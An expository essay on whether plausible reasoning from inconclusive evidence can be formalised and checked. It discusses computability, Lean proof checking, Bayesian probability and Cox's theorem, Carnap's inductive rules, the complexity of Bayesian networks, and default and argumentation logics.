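# Plausible reasoning from inconclusive evidence: can it be reduced to an algorithm, and can it be checked?

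## What plausible inference is and what it would mean to formalise it

Plausible inference is inference in which the reasons support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Doctors reason this way from symptoms to a diagnosis, and historians from documents to what happened. Deductive inference, the kind used in mathematical proofs, has long had explicit rules. Philosophers, and later mathematicians and computer scientists, have looked for equally explicit rules for plausible inference and still disagree about whether anyone could find a complete set.

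### A policeman at a broken window

Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), a physicist's textbook on reasoning under uncertainty, opens with a policeman on a dark, apparently empty street. He hears a burglar alarm and sees a jewellery shop with a broken window. A man in a mask crawls out with a bag full of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest, but nothing he has seen proves it. The man might own the shop. Perhaps he was walking home from a masquerade party without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and he climbed in to protect his stock.

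A deductive conclusion still follows from its premises whatever else one learns. For example, "if A then B" and A together imply B, and "if A then B" and the falsity of B together imply the falsity of A. The policeman's conclusion, by contrast, is defeasible, meaning that he may have to withdraw it when he learns more. Papers showing that the masked man owns the shop would be a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the support a reason gives.

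Jaynes describes several patterns of inference that are weaker than deduction. Rain by ten o'clock requires clouds before ten, so clouds at a quarter to ten make rain more plausible without proving it. The policeman's inference is weaker still, because dishonesty makes a man more likely to climb out of a window in a mask but does not require him to. His argument has the form: A would make B more plausible, B is true, so A becomes more plausible.

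Many worthless arguments have that form too. Burglars probably carry bags a little more often than other people do, so by the same pattern a stranger with a bag is a little more likely to be a burglar. The two arguments differ in weight, which the pattern does not supply. A reasoner therefore needs to know how much each reason weighs, as well as which reasons are for and against a conclusion.

The policeman's conclusion depends partly on what he knows from outside the scene. Jaynes asks the reader to imagine that every policeman met such a gentleman several times a night, and that every one of these gentlemen turned out to be innocent. Policemen would soon learn to ignore them. The right conclusion would then be different, even with the same window, mask and bag.

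Plausible inference also differs from deduction in how uncertainty accumulates over a long argument. A deductive argument can have a thousand steps and a conclusion as certain as its premises. If a plausible argument has ten steps, and each holds with probability 0.9 given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all ten hold is about 0.35.

Swanson (2024) writes in *The Principles of Probability* that deduction has complete formal systems, but that after several centuries of work nobody has formalised inductive reasoning (Swanson's name for plausible inference) in a way that everyone accepts. Such work usually aims to set a standard for good reasoning rather than to describe how people actually reason. Jaynes makes this aim explicit by designing an imaginary robot that follows an idealised common sense and need not copy human mistakes.

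### Algorithms, and an argument about their limits

Formalising plausible inference in the full sense would mean finding an algorithm for it. Logicians also call an algorithm an effective method, and *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for one: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it delivers its result after finitely many steps if carried out without error; a person with paper and pencil could in principle carry it out; and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. A function is computable if some algorithm delivers its value for every input.

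The last condition is the hardest to meet here, since the policeman's judgement looks like insight. The condition is also vague, and in 1936 Alan Turing replaced it with an exact definition based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. Alonzo Church had independently proposed a definition that looked different but turned out to pick out the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a person could calculate by rote. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because calculating by rote is an informal idea, but the agreement between the two definitions is good evidence for it. Turing's analysis also persuaded the logician Kurt Gödel, who had not been persuaded by Church's.

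Given the thesis, mathematicians can prove that some tasks have no algorithm. Church and Turing straight away proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the formula is provable. In 1948, Jaynes heard someone ask John von Neumann whether a machine could really think. Von Neumann replied that if the questioner would specify precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it. Church and Turing's result shows that this reply, taken literally, is too strong, because deciding provability is a precisely specified task that no machine can do.

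Many results of this sort rest on diagonalisation, a way of building an object that differs from every item on a list by making it disagree with each item in turn. Take a list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, each of which turns whole numbers into whole numbers, and suppose that an algorithm can work out the value of any function on the list for any input. Now define g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1. To find g(3), look up function number 3, work out its value for the input 3, and add one. Here is how a list might begin:

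| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀(x) = 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| f₁(x) = x | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| f₂(x) = x² | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| f₃(x) = 2ˣ | 1 | 2 | 4 | **8** |
| g(x) | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The function g is computable, since the recipe just given is an algorithm. But g differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from every other function on the list at that function's own number, so g is not on the list. The Open Logic Project's *Non-Primitive Recursive Functions*, part of a free logic textbook, applies this argument to one particular family of functions, but the same argument shows that any list whose values an algorithm can compute omits some computable function. Adding g to the list does not help, because the diagonal of the longer list gives another computable function that is missing from it.

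The Open Logic Project's *Partial Recursive Functions* avoids the contradiction by admitting programs that run forever on some inputs. An algorithm can list all programs of this wider kind. The program for g is then somewhere on the list, say at number k, and g(k) would have to equal itself plus one. This is no longer a contradiction, because program k never finishes on input k, so g(k) has no value. However, no algorithm can identify all the programs that always finish. If one could, it would produce the kind of complete list that the diagonal argument rules out. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam later used this style of argument against proposed rules for learning from evidence.

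### Deduction as the model of success

Deduction is an example of successful formalisation, even though no algorithm can decide which statements are provable. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a finite sequence of formal statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check each line by comparing strings of symbols. The check doesn't depend on what the symbols mean or on how the proof was found, which may have taken genius or luck.

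Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, put this into practice. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Tao (2026) reported the same day, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that an internal AI model had generated the proof, and expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it. Certification took one day, so the Lean community knew that the proof was correct before anyone could explain why it works. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how dozens of volunteers compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis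 in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning, in which case the check gives no assurance about the written version.

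The checker also needs a justification. Lean relies on a small trusted program, its kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs that people found in the kernel and in other checkers during 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Breitner responded with a new checker and a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof takes set theory for granted, so the justification still rests on assumptions, but they are ones most mathematicians already make.

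Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. The objection is fair when applied to someone who has not studied the proof. But Lean is an unusual authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

The policeman can offer nothing like this, and not just because the software is lacking. Whether a line in a formal proof is correct depends only on the axioms and the lines above it. But how strongly a mask and a broken window support a charge of theft depends on whatever else is true of the street, the town and the habits of burglars, and one more fact can reverse it. A program checking the policeman's argument line by line would therefore have no set point at which to stop looking for relevant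 facts.

### Four questions

Arguments about formalising plausible inference often run together four questions that can have different answers.

- Existence: is there an algorithm that does plausible inference as well as good human reasoners do?
- Statement: can anyone write down its rule?
- Recognition: could we be justified in accepting that rule as correct?
- Checking: can an outsider verify a single verdict?

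An algorithm can exist without anyone being able to state it. If what happens in a brain is computable, then every experienced policeman judges masked men by an algorithm he can't write out. Jaynes doubts that 24 centuries of discussion have produced an analysis of plausible reasoning that satisfies anyone besides its author. He also thinks the fact that brains can think is enough to answer worries based on Gödel and Turing. That seems too quick, because the Church-Turing thesis covers what people can do by rote. The claim that neurons do only computable things may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

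Writing a rule down also doesn't show that it is the right rule. Suppose two police forces adopt rulebooks so exact that a clerk could apply them. Under both, the clerk would find the man in the mask guilty, but the two rulebooks give different verdicts on a man on a ladder who claims to have locked himself out. At most one rulebook is correct, and writing them down doesn't settle which. Jaynes accepts that readers who dislike the robot's reasoning are free to reject it and design another, so the theory has to earn their trust. Lean's designers could go further and prove a checker sound, because deduction has an agreed standard that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Plausible inference has no standard that simple, and Putnam argued that we could never be justified in accepting a complete formalisation of it as correct.

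Suppose everyone agrees on one rulebook and it is correct. A magistrate could still be unable to check the policeman's verdict, because that means applying the rulebook to everything the policeman knew, including what he learned over years of nights on the street and cannot list. Learning the truth about the masked man would not show whether the policeman reasoned well either. If the man does turn out to own the shop, the policeman reasoned well but reached a false conclusion.

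Neither a "yes" nor a "no" to one question on the list implies the same answer to the questions below it. For example, nobody can state the rule by which the AI model found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can still check the proof.

### Cost

All four questions leave out how long an algorithm takes. A formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is a tautology if it is true whatever the truth values of its variables. The truth-table method tests for this by trying every combination of values, one per row. It is simple to state and certainly correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it as a standard example of an effective method, while noting that it is unworkable in practice for more than a few variables. Each new variable doubles the number of rows. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that tested a billion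 a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. If a formula with 100 variables is not a tautology, some row of its truth table makes it false. Searching for that row might take longer than the age of the universe, but anyone who is given the row can check it by hand.

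## Probability as a measure of plausibility

The bare form of the policeman's argument left out the weights of his reasons, and probability is one way to supply them. A reasoner gives each claim a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and uses the rules of probability to revise these numbers when evidence arrives. People who favour this approach call themselves Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman.

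### Pólya's patterns

The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya thought that plausible inference had definite rules but no definite numbers. His *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), from which Jaynes took many ideas, centres on what he called the fundamental inductive pattern: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. Jaynes's inference from clouds to rain has this form.

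In *Is it plausible?*, Mazur (2012) retells one of Pólya's examples. Leonhard Euler conjectured that 11, 19, 27 and every later number of the form 8n + 3 is a square plus twice a prime (11 = 1² + 2·5 and 19 = 3² + 2·5). He had no proof, but he showed that the conjecture would imply that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). He already believed this, so he became more confident in the conjecture. Mazur says that how much more confident Euler should have become is a matter of judgement and often depends on how surprising the consequence is.

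Pólya held that evidence changes every reasoner's confidence in the same direction, but that the size of the change may be personal, as Corfield (2001) recounts in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*. Two equally expert mathematicians who learn that a consequence of a conjecture is true could gain different amounts of confidence in the conjecture. Pólya also claimed that "you can never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences", because a machine lacks a person's background. That reason is weak, since it shows only that the machine would need to be given a background.

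Probability theory can explain the pattern. Swanson points out that it becomes a theorem there, provided that neither A nor B has probability 0 or 1. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given B. If A implies B, then "A and B" is the same claim as A, so

P(A | B) = P(A) / P(B).

Dividing the probability of A by a number below 1 increases it. Confirming a consequence that had probability 0.9 multiplies the probability of A by about 1.1, while confirming one that had probability 0.1 multiplies it by 10, so surprising consequences are stronger evidence for A.

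Mazur's comparison of two ways to test the Riemann hypothesis, which was still a conjecture in 2012, fits this well. The hypothesis implies that certain zeros of a function lie on a particular line. Finding another zero and checking that it lies on the line is a demanding test. Checking that the function isn't zero at a random point off the line is worthless, even though the hypothesis implies that too, because the function would almost certainly not be zero there even if the hypothesis were false.

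The pattern can also fail. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* raises the case in which the rival hypotheses all predict B too. Then P(B) is 1, and learning B does not make A more credible. The computer scientist Judea Pearl found a different problem, which Corfield illustrates with a lawn. Rain makes grass wet, so wet grass should make recent rain more credible. But if you can see that the sprinkler is running, the wet grass is no longer a reason to believe in rain. Similarly, a number divisible by 4 must be even, but learning that a number is either 2 or 6 shows that it is even but not divisible by 4. In both cases the reasoner has learned more than B, so even the direction of the change in A's credibility depends on what else one knows, which Pólya's patterns leave out.

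Pólya also had a calculation that seemed to count against using numbers. Astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory of gravitation predicted it would be. Pólya put the probability of finding a planet within one degree of the predicted spot at 1 in 13,100 if it could be anywhere in the sky, and at 1 in 180 if it had to lie near the plane of the other planets' orbits. If Newton's theory (A) implies the discovery (B), the theory's probability after the discovery is P(A) / P(B). This ratio cannot exceed 1, so the theory's probability before the discovery would have to be at most 1 in 180, which is absurd for such a well-confirmed theory.

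Jaynes found the mistake. P(B) was high, because anyone who already trusted Newton's theory would have expected the planet to be there. The numbers 13,100 and 180 measure how strongly the discovery favours Newton's theory over a rival that predicts another planet without saying where. Pólya accepted the correction, though he had other objections to using numbers. Jaynes saw little hope of using probability to rank real scientific theories, because the scientist's situation is too complicated.

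### Cox's theorem

Why should plausibility obey the rules of probability at all? The American physicist Richard Cox gave a well-known answer in 1946. He started from three assumptions:

- The plausibility of a claim, given some evidence, is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, given the same evidence.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true.

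For example, the plausibility that the masked man is a burglar and works alone depends on how plausible it is that he is a burglar and how plausible it is that he works alone if he is one. A function F combines these two numbers. Cox also assumed that F and the function for "not" are smooth.

The main step of the proof concerns three claims joined by "and". A reasoner can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Both routes should give the same answer, so F must be associative, meaning that F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). Cox showed that a smooth associative function is multiplication, after a change of scale if necessary. This gives the product rule: the probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. A similar argument for "not" shows that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1.

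Jaynes built his robot on this theorem. He required it to represent plausibilities as real numbers, to adjust them in directions that agree with common sense, and to be consistent. Consistency meant that different ways of reasoning to a conclusion give the same plausibility, that the robot uses all its relevant evidence, and that it assigns equal plausibilities when its knowledge is the same. Jaynes argued that only the rules of probability satisfy these conditions, and that any conflicting method produces inconsistencies if applied widely enough. If he was right, we have a reason to accept those rules as correct, somewhat as a soundness proof is a reason to accept a proof checker.

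In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first published in 1999), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern identifies a gap in these theorems. He describes a reasoner who considers twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, and its plausibility within a set is its share of the set's total weight. The exception is that when the reasoner considers the whole of the last group, he shifts a tiny weight δ from its first member to its second.

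| Weights in the group | Share of the first in the first two | Share of the first two in all three | Share of the first in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must turn the two middle numbers into the last one. The numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 can then be combined in two ways. Combining the last two gives 5/19, and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19. Combining the first two gives 3/11, and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19. The answers differ, so F is not associative, and no change of scale turns these plausibilities into probabilities. Yet Halpern proves that F can be as smooth as Cox required. The reasoner never notices a conflict, because no single chain of claims about the twelve possibilities involves 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in that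 order.

The logician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density assumption, which requires that the reasoner's plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every possible chain of three values. This takes infinitely many possibilities, so it excludes a single coin toss, as *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) notes. Adding an endless series of coin tosses to the problem gets around this, but the reasoner must then assign plausibilities to these irrelevant tosses too.

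A more attractive repair requires the reasoner to use the same F for every problem. Suppose he then meets four possibilities with weights 3, 2, 6 and 8. The first has 3/5 of the weight of the first two, the first two have 5/11 of the weight of the first three, and the first three have 11/19 of the total. His F gives two different plausibilities for the same claim, which exposes the inconsistency. Halpern regards this requirement as perhaps the most reasonable extra assumption, and thinks Jaynes implicitly made it.

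Cox had assumed outright that F is associative, as Halpern acknowledges in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. But the proof also needs an equation for the "not" function that Halpern finds hard to see as natural. Others have looked for better assumptions. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives probability for finite problems from four requirements, each preserving a property of ordinary propositional logic. *The Cox Theorem* avoids assumptions about smoothness by extending plausibility from claims to unknown quantities.

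Halpern's counterexample is a serious objection to Cox's original proof, but it gives little reason to stop using probability. Halpern's reasoner differs from a probabilistic one only by the tiny amount δ, and Halpern does not suggest giving up probability. Other arguments also support using it. The Dutch book argument, for example, shows that someone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The assumption that plausibility is a single number seems to me more doubtful than anything Halpern's example exposes.

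### The policeman's odds

Bayes's theorem, which follows from the product rule, is easiest to apply in terms of odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The theorem states that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Suppose the policeman starts with odds of 1 to 1000 that a man he meets at that hour is a burglar.

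| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the man is a burglar |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1000 |
| He wears a mask | 20 | 1 to 50 |
| The alarm is ringing | 10 | 1 to 5 |
| He climbs out of a broken window | 50 | 10 to 1 |

Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 0.91. Three reasons that are individually far from conclusive can therefore together overcome a strong presumption of innocence, a result missing from the qualitative pattern.

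The alarm's ratio of 10 is too high if breaking the window always sets it off, because it would then ring just as surely after a passing truck threw a stone through the window. Once the policeman knows the window is broken, the alarm adds no evidence, so its ratio is 1. The final odds fall to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 1/2.

The multiplication is mechanical, but deciding whether two pieces of evidence are independent requires knowing something about alarms, windows and trucks. Bayes's theorem shows that we need to know how much more likely the alarm is on one hypothesis than on the other, given everything already taken into account, but it doesn't supply that ratio.

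The starting odds matter just as much. If the policeman had begun at 1 to 100,000, the same three ratios would have left him at 1 to 10. Bayesians call a reasoner's starting probabilities the prior. The product rule constrains how the prior changes, but many priors satisfy it.

### Carnap's rule and the choice of a prior

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap hoped that logic could supply the missing numbers. He wanted a degree of confirmation, meaning a probability that evidence confers on a hypothesis by logic alone. In the 1950s he studied a family of rules for predicting which of k categories the next observation will fall into. If n_F of the n observations so far belong to category F, the probability that the next one does is

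(n_F + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ determines how slowly the reasoner learns from experience. It works as though the reasoner had already made λ observations, divided equally among the categories. With λ = 0, the prediction equals the observed fraction. As λ grows, the prediction moves towards 1/k.

Suppose a treatment has worked for 8 of 10 patients. There are two possible outcomes, so k = 2. With λ = 2, the probability that it works for the next patient is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. With λ = 10, it is (8 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.65. Both probabilities are coherent, meaning that each fits a set of probabilities that obeys all the rules. Logic gives no reason to prefer either value of λ. The better choice depends on how uniform patients are, which is a fact about the world.

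Bayesians often reply that the prior stops mattering as evidence accumulates. After 800 successes in 1000 cases, the two rules give 0.799 and 0.797. The reply is good when there is plenty of data and the starting points are not too extreme. But someone who chose λ = 100,000 would still assign a probability of 0.503, without breaking any rule of probability. The reply also doesn't help the policeman, who has to decide on the basis of one night.

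The choice of categories also matters. Before any observations, the formula gives each of k categories a probability of 1/k. If the categories for a ball in a bag are "red" and "not red", the first ball has probability 1/2 of being red. If they are "red", "blue" and "green", it has probability 1/3. This is a familiar difficulty for the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities about which we are equally ignorant. Nelson Goodman later made the choice of categories a problem in itself, and John Norton argued that every calculus of induction needs outside information of this kind. Hilary Putnam criticized Carnap's programme on grounds of computability.

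The problem is more serious for general laws. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) discusses the sunrise example made famous by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each day's sunrise has the same unknown chance of occurring, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at first. After n sunrises in a row, the probability of another tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2), as in Carnap's rule with λ = 2. Yet the probability that the sun will always rise remains zero however many sunrises one sees, because spreading the initial probability evenly over all the values gives none to the single value 1.

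Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, fixed this by giving the law that the sun always rises a prior probability of 1/2. After n sunrises, the law then has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 0.92 after ten. With a prior of 1 in 100, its probability after the same ten sunrises would be only 0.1. Costa grants that Jeffreys's choice is arbitrary, but argues that the problem of induction disappears once we ask for coherence instead of certainty. I don't think coherence is enough here, because both priors are coherent but lead to different conclusions about whether to believe the law.

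### Evidence without a number

The economist John Maynard Keynes held in 1921, as Carnap did later, that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. But he denied that this relation always has a numerical value, or even that we can always say which of two conclusions is more probable. Suppose you are about to go for a walk, and the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes thought that rain might then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, so the decision whether to take an umbrella would be arbitrary.

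Keynes also discussed an English lawsuit brought by a woman who had lost her chance to compete in the final of a beauty contest. There were 50 finalists and 12 prizes, so a judge put the average chance at about one in four. But the woman had come first in her district, and the outcome depended on one man's taste. Keynes thought that nobody could turn all this evidence into a number, and that the court reached one by ignoring part of it.

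Jaynes's main answer was that the robot has to store its plausibilities in some physical form, which he thought practically forces it to use real numbers. That doesn't follow, because a machine can just as easily store a range such as "between 0.2 and 0.6". Ranges can overlap, which leaves some claims incomparable. According to Halpern, Jaynes conceded elsewhere that plausibilities without a complete ordering might be a reasonable alternative.

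Keynes distinguished probability from what he called the weight of evidence, which is the amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. Suppose you know that one urn holds half white balls and half black, but you don't know the proportions in another. The probability of drawing a white ball may be 1/2 for both, but the judgement about the first urn rests on more evidence.

A Bayesian can represent some of this difference. Suppose you draw a white ball from each urn and put it back. The probability that the next ball is white is still 1/2 for the known urn, but rises to 2/3 for the unknown urn by Laplace's formula. Weight therefore affects how much new evidence changes a probability, although calculating that change again requires a prior. Keynes was unsure how much weight mattered in practice, and he found no principle for deciding when a reasoner has gathered enough evidence. The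 policeman faces that question when he decides whether to make an arrest or first ask who owns the shop.

### What the calculation costs

Even when people agree on a prior, working out its consequences can take too long. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, so a full table of their probabilities has over a billion entries. Pearl's Bayesian networks avoid this table by using a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly influences, and a small table of probabilities for each fact. If no fact has more than three arrows pointing to it, thirty facts need at most 240 numbers. A network with an arrow from the broken window to the alarm would also avoid counting the alarm twice, but someone still has to know to draw that arrow.

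Inference in a Bayesian network can be slow even when the network is compact. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard in general. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Inference is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula, with the formula's variables as coin tosses and extra nodes that compute whether the formula is true. The probability that the formula is true is above zero exactly when some row of its truth table makes it true, and finding out whether there is such a row can mean searching an enormous table.

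Approximating probabilities is also hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to guarantee an error below 1/2 when estimating a probability given some evidence. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so it is hard to improve on that guarantee in the worst case.

These results cover networks of every possible shape, and many useful networks are easier. Exact inference is fast if there is at most one path between any two facts, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and each fact has few direct influences. It is also manageable when the network divides into small overlapping clusters. For example, a thousand yes-or-no facts in clusters of ten require tables with about a million entries in total. Dagum and Luby later found a fast approximation method for networks with no probabilities very close to 0 or 1, when there are only a few pieces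 of evidence. Real problems may not meet these conditions.

Updating can be uncomputable as well as slow. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2011 that two quantities can have a computable joint distribution even though no algorithm computes the distribution of one given the exact value of the other. So a reasoner could have an explicit prior but no algorithm for updating it. The example involves quantities that vary continuously. Updating is computable if the evidence is an event with positive probability, or if the measurement includes independent random noise with a suitably well-behaved, computable distribution. Since real measurements are noisy, NP-hardness is probably the bigger practical problem.

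Computability also restricts which priors a reasoner can use. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers learners who try to predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. If some computable learner can master a class of sequences, some computable Bayesian can too. But powerful computable Bayesians do not, in general, become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see, and they cannot always use a prior that includes all their relevant background knowledge.

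## Logics of reasons that can be defeated

To use Bayes's theorem, the policeman needs a prior and a likelihood ratio for every piece of evidence, and real policemen rarely have either. They are more likely to think that a masked man who climbs out of a broken window with a bag is a thief, unless something shows otherwise. Several logics represent this kind of reasoning using rules and exceptions instead of numbers.

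Logicians call these logics non-monotonic, because new premises can remove an old conclusion. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" in the philosophy of law in 1948. According to John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, AI researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980 without knowing the philosophical work. Pollock was an American philosopher who also built OSCAR, a computer program that reasons defeasibly.

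### Default rules

Ray Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, is one of the best-known systems. Its rules have the form

A : B / C

which means: if A holds, and B is consistent with everything you accept, conclude C. For example, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, write "professors normally teach" as

professor(x) : teaches(x) / teaches(x).

If all you know about Jones is that she is a professor, you conclude that she teaches. If you then learn that she chairs her department and that chairs never teach, supposing that she teaches is no longer consistent with what you know, so the rule that professors teach stops applying to her.

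The phrase "everything you accept" makes the definition circular, because what you accept depends on which defaults you apply. Reiter solved this by guessing a set of conclusions and then testing it. To test the guess, you start from the known facts, apply every default whose condition B is consistent with the guess, and add all logical consequences. If the result is exactly the set you guessed, that set is an extension, meaning a set of beliefs someone could reasonably hold given the facts and the defaults.

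The standard example of a conflict is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not:

quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

republican(x) : not pacifist(x) / not pacifist(x)

There are four sets to test.

| Guess about Nixon | Defaults that apply | Conclusions they give | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the facts | Both | Pacifist and not pacifist | No |
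| Pacifist | Quaker rule | Pacifist | Yes |
| Not pacifist | Republican rule | Not pacifist | Yes |
| Pacifist and not pacifist | Neither | None | No |

This gives two extensions that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) distinguishes two ways to respond. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in every extension, and so has no opinion about Nixon's pacifism. A credulous reasoner treats a conclusion as acceptable if it is in at least one extension, which can help to set out the options before choosing between them.

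Some sets of defaults have no extension. Suppose the only rule is "if it is consistent that the shop is closed, conclude that it is open". If you don't draw the conclusion, the rule applies and you should draw it. Once you have, the rule no longer applies and nothing supports the conclusion. This can't happen when each default's B is the same as its C, as in the examples of Jones and Nixon.

### Rebutting and undercutting

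Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a conclusion is false. Suppose you have seen many swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. His report is a rebutting defeater even though it is inconclusive, since he could be mistaken.

Now Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater: you can no longer infer the truth about swans from Herbert's report, but you have gained no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by luck. Walton, Tindale and Gordon (2014), in *Applying Recent Argumentation Methods to Some Ancient Examples of Plausible Reasoning*, discuss another of Pollock's examples, in which an object looks red but a red light is shining on it. The light undercuts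 the reason for thinking that the object is red, but the object may still be red, because red things look red in red light too.

The policeman could come across both kinds of defeater. Papers showing that the masked man owns the shop would rebut the charge of theft. News of a masquerade party around the corner would undercut the mask as a reason for suspicion, but would not explain the broken window. In Bayesian terms, the papers are new evidence with a likelihood ratio for theft below 1, while news of the party moves the mask's ratio towards 1.

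### Argumentation frameworks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to decide which arguments to accept by looking only at which arguments attack which others. In his argumentation frameworks, a set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. One can find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends until there is nothing to add.

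The swan example has three arguments:

- A: every swan seen so far was white, so all swans are white.
- B: Herbert denies that all swans are white, so some are not.
- C: Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, so Herbert's report is no reason to believe B's conclusion.

A and B attack each other, because their conclusions conflict. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

| Round | Accepted arguments | Reason |
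|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C has no attackers |
| 2 | A and C | A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B |
| 3 | A and C | Nothing accepted attacks C, so B remains undefended |

The grounded extension is therefore {A, C}. Simon's remark restores the conclusion that all swans are white, even though it isn't about swans.

Without Simon, A and B each have an attacker, so the first round adds nothing and the grounded extension is empty. Pollock calls this collective defeat. For example, if one reliable person tells you that it is raining outside and another tells you that it isn't, you should withhold judgement. Dung also defined preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that have no internal attacks and defend all their members. Without Simon, these are {A} and {B}, matching the two extensions in the Nixon diamond.

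Finding the grounded extension is easy once the framework is complete. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a hundred arguments need at most 101 rounds. Building the framework is harder, because someone has to find the arguments and decide which attacks succeed. If the first person is much more reliable than the second about the weather, we should believe the first, but someone has to compare their reliability before the framework is complete.

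### Plausible Logic

Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, proposes seventeen principles for judging logics of this kind. Three are desirable. The other fourteen are necessary, meaning that a logic that violates any of these fourteen does not do plausible reasoning at all. His own system, Plausible Logic, satisfies all the necessary principles and one of the desirable ones, though he leaves the proofs to a forthcoming book.

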